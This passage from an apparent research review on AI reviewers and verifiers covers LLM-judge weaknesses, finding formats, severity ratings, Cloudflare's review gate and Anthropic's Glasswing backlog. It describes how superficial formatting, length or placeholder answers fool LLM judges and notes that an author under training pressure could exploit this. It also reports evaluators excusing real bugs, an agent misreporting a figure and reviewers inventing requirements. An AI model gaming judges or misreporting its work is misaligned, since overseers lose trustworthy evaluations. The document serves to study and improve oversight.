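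Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested for self-preference on decisions a program could check. Models wrote drafts that broke an instruction, such as a formatting rule, then decided whether to accept an edit that the program had confirmed would fix the problem. Across 85 comparisons, they rejected good edits to their own drafts 5 percentage points less often than models seeing the drafts for the first time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points.

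Self-preference is a risk with some models and tasks, but a model can also be too hard on its own work. In Tanveer's experiment, the self-reviewer rejected 35% of its own correct answers.

### Persuasive surface quality

Polished presentation can make bad work look better to a model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using pairs of responses for which people had already picked the better one. A model rewrote each pair to add a superficial feature, such as attractive formatting or a confident tone, to the worse response and remove it from the better one. The researchers then counted how often judges that had chosen correctly before the rewrite chose wrongly after it.

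Attractive formatting reversed 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices, extra length 11%, a confident tone 6% and citations 3%. Extra length reversed 31% of o4-mini's correct choices and 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Some of the switches from right to wrong choices reflect instability, because the same manipulations also turned some wrong choices into right ones. Across all 12 kinds of manipulation and 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2 percentage points in accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net loss was over 21 points. These are older models, and choosing between two responses isn't the same as approving or rejecting one.

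*Checking the Checkers* describes a cruder failure in reviewers that judge a single answer. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 81% of answers that contained only a symbol or a generic phrase for introducing reasoning, and GPT-4o approved 15%. An author under pressure to get approvals, for instance during training, could learn to exploit this weakness.

### Reading without testing

A reviewer that only reads the work can approve something that fails as soon as anyone uses it. Giving the reviewer tools is not enough to prevent this. The Anthropic evaluator could operate the application in a browser but still missed bugs because it chose easy tests.

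Farrag observed a different misuse of tools when he let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute code while reviewing 300 short programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It ran the submitted program unchanged once. It still rejected all 157 buggy programs, so reading was enough to catch these bugs. But it also rejected 26 of the 143 correct programs, and running the originals might have exposed some of these errors.

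In the same study, giving the six ordinary reviewers the results of running each requirement's examples lowered their acceptance of buggy programs by 0.5 percentage points. They already caught about 99% of these programs, so there was little room for improvement. The result is weak evidence about large applications, where a reviewer can't trace every path by reading.

The medical-image experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of test matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, 66% of the mistaken approvals stayed the same, so those verdicts apparently depended little on the details of the original image.

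MirageCheck, a method for reducing false approvals, has the model identify a visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival one. A fresh copy of the model then checks the image for that difference without seeing either answer, and its observation determines whether the approval stands. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that asked the model to judge independently of the proposed answer. Balanced accuracy also improved, so the method wasn't simply rejecting more answers, right and wrong alike.

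### Empty reviews counted as approvals

Sometimes the software records an approval that the model never gave. This happens when the reviewer returns nothing, or text that the software can't read, and the software treats the lack of a rejection as an approval.

In an early run of Tanveer's experiment, a limit on tokens per minute cut off one reviewer's output, and the resulting empty reviews counted as approvals on 29% of the problems. Tanveer shortened the input and reran every review, but 16% of that reviewer's responses were still unreadable. Its catch rate was 56% overall, or about 67% on the readable reviews if the unreadable ones were spread evenly over right and wrong answers.

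If a share u of reviews is lost at random and the software approves the work in those cases, a catch rate of c falls to c·(1 − u). A reviewer that would catch 80% of faults catches only 57% when 29% of its reviews are lost. The false-rejection rate falls by the same proportion, so the pipeline may seem to judge sound work more accurately than before.

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' outputs had missing or mismatched fields and received no label. Unlike the other causes of leniency, unreadable verdicts can be handled without a better model or prompt. The software can record an empty or unreadable response as a failed review, run the review again, and withhold approval until it receives an explicit verdict.

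## What should a finding, and an approval, contain?

A finding should let the author locate the problem, confirm it is real and decide what to do, without repeating the reviewer's search. An approval should list what the reviewer checked and what it did not check.

### A worked example

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on CriticGPT, use a short Python function that ChatGPT wrote. It had to open the file at a given path but refuse access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. It converts the path to an absolute one and then checks how it begins. In simplified form:

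```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith('/safedir'):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

The check compares characters, not directory names. The path `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so it passes, although the file is in a different directory.

A reviewer that answers "looks good" has approved a security hole, and its reply doesn't show whether it read the function. "Consider improving security" is true but hardly more useful, because the author might respond by blocking paths that contain `..`, which `abspath` already resolves, and leave the real hole open.

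CriticGPT did much better. It warned about similarly named directories and symlinks (file system entries that point to another location), and recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. But it gave no example path, and the function it recommended solves only the problem of similar names. If `/safedir/link` points to `/etc`, the path `/safedir/link/passwd` passes both the old check and the new one, because `abspath` doesn't follow links. The author would also need `os.path.realpath`, which follows links.

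A complete finding for the directory-name bug could look like this:

```json
{
  "location": "if not full_path.startswith('/safedir'):",
  "issue": "The check accepts directories whose names merely begin with 'safedir'.",
  "requirement": "Refuse access to files outside /safedir.",
  "evidence": "For path='/safedir_backup/keys.txt', abspath leaves the path unchanged and startswith('/safedir') returns True, so the function raises no error.",
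  "consequence": "Anyone who controls the path can open files in such a directory, if the program has permission to read them.",
  "severity": "high",
  "fix": "Require os.path.commonpath([full_path, '/safedir']) == '/safedir', and add this path as a test.",
  "confidence": "high"
}
```

The symlink problem should be a separate finding, because a different input triggers it and the author could fix one problem without the other.

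### What each field prevents

Giving the **location** as an exact quotation saves the author from searching for it. A program can also check that the quoted text exists, which would stop many findings about nonexistent code, like those Jain and colleagues reported. Some problems have no single line, such as a missing safeguard that several files should share. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in whole codebases, has the reviewer attach such a problem to the most relevant file, set the line number to zero and name every file involved.

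The **issue** is a claim that someone could show to be false. A correct location isn't enough, because a reviewer can point to the right line for the wrong reason. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives no credit for a finding that matches a known vulnerability only by location. Naming the **requirement** the work violates makes it harder for the reviewer to impose its own standards.

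The **consequence** helps the author decide whether a real problem matters. Paina and colleagues had models look for bugs in 20 code repositories, and a panel of model judges confirmed about 85% of the findings it checked. But the researchers estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. **Severity** summarizes the consequence as a level that software can act on.

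A recommended **fix** can show whether the reviewer understood the problem, even if the author doesn't adopt it. Paina and colleagues make this field optional. Their reviewer should omit it if the right behaviour is unclear or the repair needs a substantial redesign, rather than write something like "review and correct the logic".

**Confidence** is how sure the reviewer is that the problem exists, while severity is how much it would matter. In the path example, `FileAccessError` isn't a built-in Python exception. If the program never defines it, the function will still refuse access, but with an unexpected error. McAleese and colleagues print only part of the program, so a definition could come later. This finding would have low severity and low confidence. A suspected password leak could have high severity and equally low confidence. Without separate fields, the reviewer would have to overstate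 its certainty or understate the danger.

Paina and colleagues define the confidence levels by what the reviewer has done. High means the reviewer has identified a specific input or caller that triggers the bug and has checked for obvious safeguards that might prevent it. Medium means at least one step rests on an unverified assumption. Low means the code resembles a known kind of bug, but something elsewhere may prevent it. They warn that a reviewer that marks most of its findings "high" is probably overconfident.

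### Ranking the evidence

The path example could come with evidence of four strengths, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | In the path example |
|---|---|
| Failure reproduced through the normal entry point | Calling the function with `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` returns an open file |
| Failure reproduced in an isolated part | `"/safedir_backup/keys.txt".startswith("/safedir")` returns `True` |
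| Reasoning traced from a specific input | The evidence in the finding above |
| Bare assertion | "`startswith` is insecure" |

A failure in an isolated part of a program is weaker evidence because another part may block the input before it gets there. Paina and colleagues required the model judges that validated findings to trigger each bug through an entry point that real users call. The judges also had to identify the most likely reason for a false alarm, such as an earlier safeguard, and design their test to run through that safeguard.

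The failure must also come from the work under review. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models reviewing patches (sets of code changes) that coding agents wrote to fix reported issues. In their development tests, an unrelated execution error led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. Their system therefore runs each generated test on the old code first and keeps it only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code. When a test still failed, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. That is only moderately strong evidence, since about 74% of the patches in the set were defective anyway.

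Reviewers judged patches much more accurately when they had much better evidence. With organised but unchecked notes about each patch, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of defective patches and rejected 62% of sound ones. With the official test results, it judged all 122 patches correctly. Those tests also defined which patches were correct, so the experiment shows that a reviewer can use a decisive result, but not that it can obtain one. Even with the test results, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the sound patches. Small models sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence showed that they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act directly on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

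A counterexample can expose a fault in a proof, much as running a program can expose a fault in code. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues had collected. One solution, which the original experts had marked correct, claimed that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every interior cut must run all the way across. Nie and colleagues give a counterexample that anyone can check by drawing it: a square with one wide rectangle on top and two small squares side by side below. The cut between the small squares stops halfway up, and no three pieces share a corner.

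A counterexample is good evidence only if it meets all the conditions of the claim it attacks. Nie and colleagues therefore have a second model restate the exact claim and check the counterexample against every condition before accepting the finding.

### Requirements and work, not the author's summary

A reviewer needs the original requirements because it can't tell from the work alone what the author left out. Of the 154 patches by GPT-5.4 that Guo and colleagues studied, 101 were defective, and in 76 of those the fault was an omission. In one of these, the author had to make a database query reject values other than true and false. The patch added a check and a test and looked complete, but the check still let 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

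On nine patches with real omissions, Llama-3.1-8B approved all nine when given only the patch, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Adding the author's full log didn't reliably fix this, as Qwen-2.5-32B caught 17% of omissions with it. On 15 other patches, from which the researchers had deliberately removed a piece of logic, telling Llama what was missing raised its catch rate from 7% to 100%. The reviewer could use a correct list of what to look for, but in practice somebody has to write that list without knowing what the patch is missing.

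The author's summary can help with this, but it isn't proof. In the same study, authors' reports revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions. A reviewer that relied on those reports would have missed the other five, and an author that hides its omissions would reveal fewer. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* instructs its security reviewers not to "infer safety from stated intent."

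Summaries also contain false claims. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to look up the performance of an image-captioning model. The agent opened the right paper, which gave an improvement of 2.8%, but reported 6.2%. A reviewer that saw only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt the figure.

The order in which the reviewer sees information also matters. In early versions of their system, Rosset and colleagues had a model write the success criteria and grade the agent in one step, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. They now have the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did.

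### What an approval should record

An approval should list each requirement with the evidence that the work meets it, the tests the reviewer ran and anything it didn't examine. The review of a corrected path function might read:

```json
{
  "verdict": "approve",
  "requirements": [
    {"text": "Open the file at the given path",
     "status": "met",
     "evidence": "/safedir/a.txt opens"},
    {"text": "Refuse access to files outside /safedir",
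     "status": "met",
     "evidence": "Refuses /safedir_backup/keys.txt and /safedir/link/passwd"}
  ],
  "tests_run": ["pytest test_paths.py: 3 passed"],
  "not_examined": ["Windows paths",
                   "A link that changes between the check and the opening of the file"],
  "findings": []
}
```

A rejection can use the same schema, with findings like the one above placed in the last list. The verdict can be "approve", "approve with comments", "reject" or "could not verify", and each requirement is "met", "not met" or "could not verify". Software can then refuse an approval that skips a requirement or cites a test missing from the reviewer's command log. The next person can use the list of unexamined matters to see where to look. For example, this approval isn't sufficient if the program will run on Windows.

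An approval should describe the tests that were run, because a pass may mean very little. Guo and colleagues let their system approve a patch when it passed one newly generated test, and only 30% of the approved patches were correct. About 26% of all the patches in the set were correct, so passing the test added almost no information. They conclude that one passing test can't establish that a patch is correct.

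A reviewer without a "could not verify" option has to guess when it lacks evidence. Guo and colleagues' system first ran automatic checks, which settled 36 of 121 patches. Llama-3.1-8B reviewed the other 85, declined to decide on only 13, and made 19 of the system's 21 false rejections. Based on the reported rates, the whole system approved 19 patches, 15 of them defective.

A reviewer can also overuse the option. When shown only the patch, GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 126 of 137 submissions that contained no code changes and should obviously have been rejected. Guo and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of cases the reviewer decides, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. A reviewer that always answers "could not verify" has no risk but also no coverage, and is as uninformative as one that always approves. Requiring a reason, such as "no access to the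 payment service", makes the answer more useful because somebody can then supply what was missing.

### Three published formats

Nie and colleagues' review format is for mathematical solutions, the one in *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is for automated research projects, and Rosset and colleagues' format is for agents that use websites.

| | Nie and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Rosset and colleagues |
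|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Exact quotation, or "whole solution" | No field | Step at which the failure occurred |
| Issue | The claim under attack and why it fails | Part of the revision instruction | Error type and explanation |
| Evidence | Reasoning within the issue | No field, but a later step checks the critic's claims | Screenshots and the record of actions |
| Consequence | Chain from the error to the conclusion | No field | Points lost, and whether the user's goal was met |
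| Fix | No field | An instruction for each quality | No field |
| Confidence | Share of repeated checks that confirm a serious error | A number from 0 to 1 for each quality | No field |

Nie and colleagues use a format that makes each finding easy to check. Before reporting an error, the reviewer must confirm that the solution actually makes the claim, explain why the claim fails, trace how that affects the conclusion, and check that the error isn't just a gap a competent reader could easily fill. A second model then labels the finding "not real", "minor" or "substantial".

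Nie and colleagues also tested whether a specific finding is easier to judge than a whole solution. They scored models by the probability of ranking a random faulty item as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on individual findings. The comparison is imperfect because people labelled the solutions, while another model labelled the findings.

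The critic in SciDER returns PASS or REVISE, plus a confidence and a revision instruction for each of three qualities: accuracy, completeness and neutrality. The instructions show the author what to change, but one like "correct the sample size" doesn't include the error's location or the critic's evidence. In an approval step, either a human expert reviews the feedback or another agent checks the critic's claims against the files, which partly makes up for these omissions. Lin and colleagues tested the system with and without two other components, but not the critic, so their results don't show how well this format works.

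Rosset and colleagues have the most detailed rules on evidence. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the reviewer trusts the screenshot. The agent fails if it contradicts what was on the screen, makes a claim with no basis, or misses something it should have looked at, for example by checking only one of two divisions before naming the best team in a league. But the agent may report that a business has no online booking if no page shows any. The system grades each run twice, first from the agent's written actions and then with the screenshots. Otherwise the reviewer might find support in an image for a claim the agent had guessed.

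On 140 runs labelled by experts, Rosset and colleagues' system caught 99% of the failures but also rejected 32% of the successes. An older reviewer, from the WebVoyager benchmark, caught 55% and rejected 24%. When they gave the older reviewer the same model as their own system, it caught 90% but rejected 44%, so both the model and the newer design helped. These results are for the whole design, not just the evidence rules.

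In a second set of runs, annotators judged each run before and after reading the system's review. They changed 34 judgements of whether the run had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator reported rechecking the screenshots and finding no evidence in them for services the agent had listed. Annotators could have made some of the other changes simply because they deferred to the system.

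### Avoiding invented problems

A reviewer may invent problems if the format requires it to report some. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to contain imaginary bugs and nitpicks, although they also covered more of the real problems. A prompt can add to the pressure to report problems. In *CR-Bench* (2026), one reviewer gets its first review back with the message that it "likely MISSED important bugs", even if that review was complete.

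Even a list of possible problems can lead a reviewer to reject sound work. Guo and colleagues gave three reviewers 61 correct patches with organised notes that included unchecked suggestions about what might be missing. The reviewers approved only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61. SciDER's format carries a similar risk because it has an instruction for every quality even when the verdict is PASS.

Reviewers invent requirements as well as bugs. In one task from Rosset and colleagues, an agent had to find a concert and then songs by the performers. The early grading system also checked for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, which the user had not requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. When graded only on the real requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

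The simplest way to discourage a reviewer from inventing findings is to tell it that an empty list is acceptable. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) does this, as do Paina and colleagues and Nie and colleagues, who add "Do not pad the list." Making the fix optional removes another reason to invent something, and a low confidence level lets the reviewer report a suspicion honestly. It is unclear how much permission to return an empty list helps by itself.

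An empty list also makes it easier for a careless reviewer to skip the work, so it should count as an approval only alongside the record of requirements and tests. If the list is missing, the review has failed. Paina and colleagues apply a similar rule to their judges, discarding any run in which a judge writes its verdict as ordinary prose instead of in the required format.

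## How should severity be defined and turned into a decision?

Severity should describe what happens if nobody fixes the problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary for its public record of security flaws found by AI, defines it as "the assessor's rating of impact", with four levels from low to critical. A rule can then turn the ratings into a verdict, but inaccurate ratings will make the verdict unreliable.

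### Consequence, confidence and likelihood

A useful definition of severity names outcomes that two readers could agree on. Alarming language is a poor guide, because a reviewer can write "serious concern" about a missing comment or mention in passing that the program deletes users' files. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) comes close to this with three levels. A critical finding "will cause an outage or is exploitable", a warning is a measurable regression or concrete risk, and a suggestion is an improvement worth considering.

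A severity rating should leave out likelihood (the chance that a real fault causes harm in use) as well as confidence. Suppose the confidence is q, the likelihood is ℓ and the harm would cost I. If holding up the work costs B, blocking it is worthwhile when

q·ℓ·I > B.

In an invented example, a delay costs $100. The reviewer is 50% sure it has found a fault that, if real, has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $500, which is more than the delay costs, so the team should block the work. A misaligned button that is certain to appear but would cost only $20 doesn't justify the delay. A reviewer that rated severity by confidence or likelihood would wrongly rank the button above the $50,000 fault.

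Although the three factors are multiplied together, a team should record them separately because different evidence changes each one. A successful test raises q but not I, and moving an internal program onto the public internet raises ℓ. A team may also refuse to risk some losses, however unlikely, and it can't apply that policy if it records only the product.

The likelihood and impact of a security flaw can diverge widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's effort to find flaws in important software, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could use it to forge certificates and make a fake bank website look legitimate. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws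 credited to Anthropic, and the wolfSSL flaw isn't one of them. That is evidence about how likely exploitation is, but it doesn't reduce the harm a forged certificate could do.

The standard scale for security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), combines the damage an attack would do with how easy the attack is. The base score runs from 0 to 10, and *Narratives Mislead* (2026) lists the bands as low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) explains that the metrics behind this score describe traits of the flaw that stay the same over time and in every setting. A team therefore can't tell from a high score whether an attacker can reach the flaw in its own product.

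Models rate some of these metrics better than others. In *From Description to Score* (2025), they were most accurate on how an attacker reaches the system and whether a user must do something first, and less accurate on the privileges an attacker needs and the effect on the system's availability. On attack complexity, where always answering "low" would have been right 83% of the time, GPT-5 was the best model but improved on the baseline by less than 1%. *Narratives Mislead* found that models' errors on real reports tend to go in particular directions, so averaging several ratings may not remove them.

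How easily someone would notice a fault also matters. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of simulation agents by impact and detectability. If the instructions call for a time step of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 is a "benign" error because the run is slower but still valid. Using 10 is "loud" because the simulation crashes immediately. Using 3 is "silent" because the run finishes but produces plausible, physically wrong data. A crash alerts the author even without a reviewer, so silent errors deserve more of the reviewer's attention.

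### Ranking a backlog

Ranking matters most when a reviewer reports more problems than people can check. Project Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings by November 2, 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count, from the project's public ledger, of 4,866 findings reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). On either count, more than 85% of the reported flaws had no known fix.

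People's time is the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers then have to design the fixes, and Anthropic reports that some asked it to slow down.

Severity ratings let a team check the most serious findings first. As of May, Anthropic's model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. A team that could check only 6,000 flaws would reach about 1,600 of the high or critical ones if it worked in random order. If it started with the highest ratings, it could spend all 6,000 checks on them.

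Anthropic rates its findings and prioritizes the high and critical ones, so a lack of ranking didn't cause this backlog. Ranking sets the order in which people look at flaws, but somebody still has to check and fix them.

### Inflated and deflated severity

The early Glasswing ratings were often too high. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reassessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical, downgrading about 31% of the real flaws. The sample excluded findings with lower ratings, so it doesn't measure how many serious flaws the model underrated.

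The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had a similar experience. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent them 45 suspected vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

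The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but overstated the severity of most. curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports the project had received earlier in the year.

A reviewer may overrate a flaw because it lacks the project's definition of an attack. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) says Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Maintainers can tell the scanner how to rate severity and which inputs may be malicious. Anthropic also keeps the ratings from the model, an outside firm and the maintainer in separate fields. Any team that does the same can measure how often its reviewer's ratings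 are too high or too low.

Critical labels, like rejections, lose precision when serious faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 findings are truly critical, and the reviewer mislabels 10% of those and 10% of the rest. It labels 45 critical findings correctly but also labels 95 lesser ones as critical, so only 45 of its 140 critical labels (32%) are right. Readers who often see the label used wrongly may stop treating "critical" as urgent. The other five critical findings are among the 860 given a lower label, so a gate that blocks only findings labeled critical will let them through.

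The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder deflated severity in this way when it found real problems and then excused them. The team can make this harder by requiring the reviewer to describe the consequence before choosing the level whose written definition fits it. The reviewer may still misjudge the consequence, but someone else can check the description and correct the rating.

### Cloudflare's review system

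Cloudflare first gave a model the code changes and asked it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare then built a system with up to seven specialist reviewers, covering code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the AGENTS.md files that give coding agents their instructions.

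The system runs when an engineer opens a merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer. Large changes, and any change to a security-sensitive file, get the full set of specialists.

Each of Cloudflare's specialist reviewers has a list of what to flag and what to ignore. The security reviewer must not flag "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions" or problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect. It also must not suggest extra layers of defence where the main one is adequate, or recommend trying another library. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompt, because developers quickly learn to ignore a stream of speculative warnings.

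But the exclusion for unlikely preconditions removes a finding based on likelihood alone, before anyone considers its impact. A rare fault that could expose every customer's data might never be recorded. Similarly, the word "exploitable" in the definition of "critical" doesn't specify what an attacker would gain. Taken literally, the definition could let a flaw that reveals only a version number block a merge.

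The specialists send their findings to a coordinator, which runs on a more capable model. It merges duplicates, moves findings to the right category and re-judges their severity. It also drops speculation, nitpicks, false alarms and findings that contradict the project's conventions. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code. It then chooses a verdict:

| Findings | Verdict | Action in GitLab |
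|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | Approve |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | Approve |
| Some warnings, no risk to production | Approved with comments | Approve |
| Multiple warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraw any earlier approval by the system |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | Request changes and block the merge |

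A human reviewer can override Cloudflare's system by commenting "break glass", for example to release an urgent fix. The system then approves the merge request regardless of what the AI found. If an engineer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged" to a finding, the coordinator treats it as resolved, and Cloudflare lists no exception for critical findings. If the engineer disagrees with the finding, the coordinator reads the argument and either resolves the finding or argues back. At each new review, the coordinator repeats any finding that is still unfixed and unresolved.

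Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Cloudflare breaks down the findings by reviewer, and the last column below follows from its counts:

| Reviewer | Critical | Warning | Suggestion | Total | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 | 74,898 | 8.6% |
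| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 5,032 | 9,518 | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Engineering rules | 224 | 4,411 | 5,019 | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| AGENTS.md | 18 | 2,675 | 4,185 | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Release | 19 | 321 | 405 | 745 | 2.6% |
| Sum of rows | 7,425 | 57,536 | 80,246 | 145,207 | 5.1% |

Two of Cloudflare's statements conflict with this table. The company reports 159,103 findings in total, or about 1.2 per run, but the rows add up to 145,207, or about 1.1 per run. It also says the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but the code quality reviewer's proportion is more than twice as high. There may be fewer distinct problems than either total, because the system reports unfixed findings again.

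Engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other, but it doesn't show that the reviewer is accurate, because engineers would have no reason to override a reviewer that approved everything. Even if each critical finding in the table came from a different merge request, about 85% of merge requests would have had none, so most engineers probably had no block to override.

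Engineers can also deal with a false alarm without the override, by replying "won't fix" or making a harmless change. They may use the override because of an urgent release or an outage at the model provider rather than a mistaken finding. To estimate accuracy, Cloudflare would have to check samples of both the approved and the blocked merge requests for real faults.

### Fixed thresholds and overall judgement

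Cloudflare's rule that any critical finding blocks the merge is a fixed threshold, as are GitHub's "Warning and above" setting and the minimum scores in Anthropic's application builder. Software can apply such a rule, and the same ratings always produce the same verdict, but one wrong rating can decide the outcome.

This risk grows with the number of findings. If a sound piece of work receives n minor findings, and the reviewer independently inflates each one to critical with probability i, the chance of a false rejection is

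1 − (1 − i)ⁿ.

If i is 2%, one finding gives a 2% chance of a false rejection, and ten findings give an 18% chance. Long lists of minor findings can therefore cause wrong verdicts as well as waste the author's time.

An overall judgement can account for how findings combine. A login page with no limit on attempts and a four-digit password-reset code might each merit a warning, but together they let an attacker guess their way into accounts. Cloudflare allows for such cases by asking the coordinator whether multiple warnings suggest a pattern. The rubric gives no maximum number of warnings, so two runs could produce different verdicts from the same findings.

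A points system is more predictable but can add up problems that don't belong together. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scores code reviewers by giving each critical finding 4 points, each high finding 2, each medium finding 1 and each low finding 0.5. Those weights are reasonable for comparing reviewers. In a gate, however, eight low findings, such as spelling mistakes, would block a release just as one critical finding, such as a data leak, would.

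A sensible compromise is to fix the threshold for critical findings and allow judgement only to make the verdict stricter. Cloudflare's rubric roughly follows this pattern, except that the coordinator can lower a finding's severity before the threshold applies. The rule should also account for the reviewer's confidence. If a finding would be critical if true but the reviewer can't confirm it, the pipeline can withhold approval until a test or a person confirms it or rules it out.

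Cloudflare says its rubric is deliberately biased toward approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean merge request doesn't block it. This differs from approval by default because the finding remains on record for the author to fix, and a critical finding still blocks the merge. By the inequality above, such a bias makes sense when the expected harm from the problem flagged is smaller than the harm from delaying the merge.

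The record is only useful if somebody acts on it, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many warnings engineers fixed after an approval. Findings that the coordinator drops don't appear in its review comment, so if the coordinator wrongly drops a real problem, the engineer sees the same result as if the reviewer had missed it.

### Severity in proof checking

In a proof, severity can also decide what the reviewer checks next. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) divides problems into two classes. A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning, as in the paper's example of claiming that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 10 > 1, because −5 isn't greater than 3. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, such as swapping a limit and an integral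 without showing that the swap is allowed.

After finding a critical error, the reviewer stops checking any step that depends on it but continues with independent parts. If a proof treats odd and even numbers separately, an error in the odd case doesn't stop the reviewer from checking the even case. After finding a justification gap, the reviewer explains what is missing, assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks the remaining steps.

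This procedure keeps one early mistake from producing a long list of findings about its consequences. The author also learns whether filling a gap would complete the proof or the later steps have their own problems. A finding of either class rules out a verdict of "correct", because the prompt requires rigorous justification for every step. Unlike Cloudflare's levels, which determine whether the work can go ahead, these classes determine how the review proceeds.

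Huang and Yang report that their reviewer seldom misses critical errors. Some errors it calls critical are less serious, but nearly all need some revision. Some of the justification gaps it flags are so nearly trivial that mathematicians wouldn't count them as gaps. These are impressions from using the system, not measured rates, and they are more optimistic than later test results. Even GPT-5.5 missed over a quarter of the invalid proofs in a deliberately difficult collection by Kong and colleagues.

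The two classes also don't rank problems purely by consequence. Huang and Yang note that a major gap can invalidate the whole proof if nobody can repair it, while a minor one may just reflect a concise argument. In the one olympiad problem their pipeline failed to solve, a proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that every tile lay entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. But a tile covering several rows can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. A reviewer that classed this assumption as a gap would accept it for the sake of argument and might find the remaining steps sound. The severity of a gap is unknown until someone proves the missing step, so a pipeline shouldn't treat it as minor before then.

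## Do detailed criticism and a recommended fix lead to better revisions?

Specific criticism usually leads to better revisions than a bare rejection or general advice, but the benefit ranges from very large to barely measurable. The value of a recommended fix is less certain because most experiments test the diagnosis and the fix together. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of a severity label.

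To measure the effect of feedback's content, researchers have to keep the author and draft the same and change only the feedback. Other experiments change a model's training text and then test the trained model. Their results show what a model can learn from criticism, which may differ from how an author uses a review.

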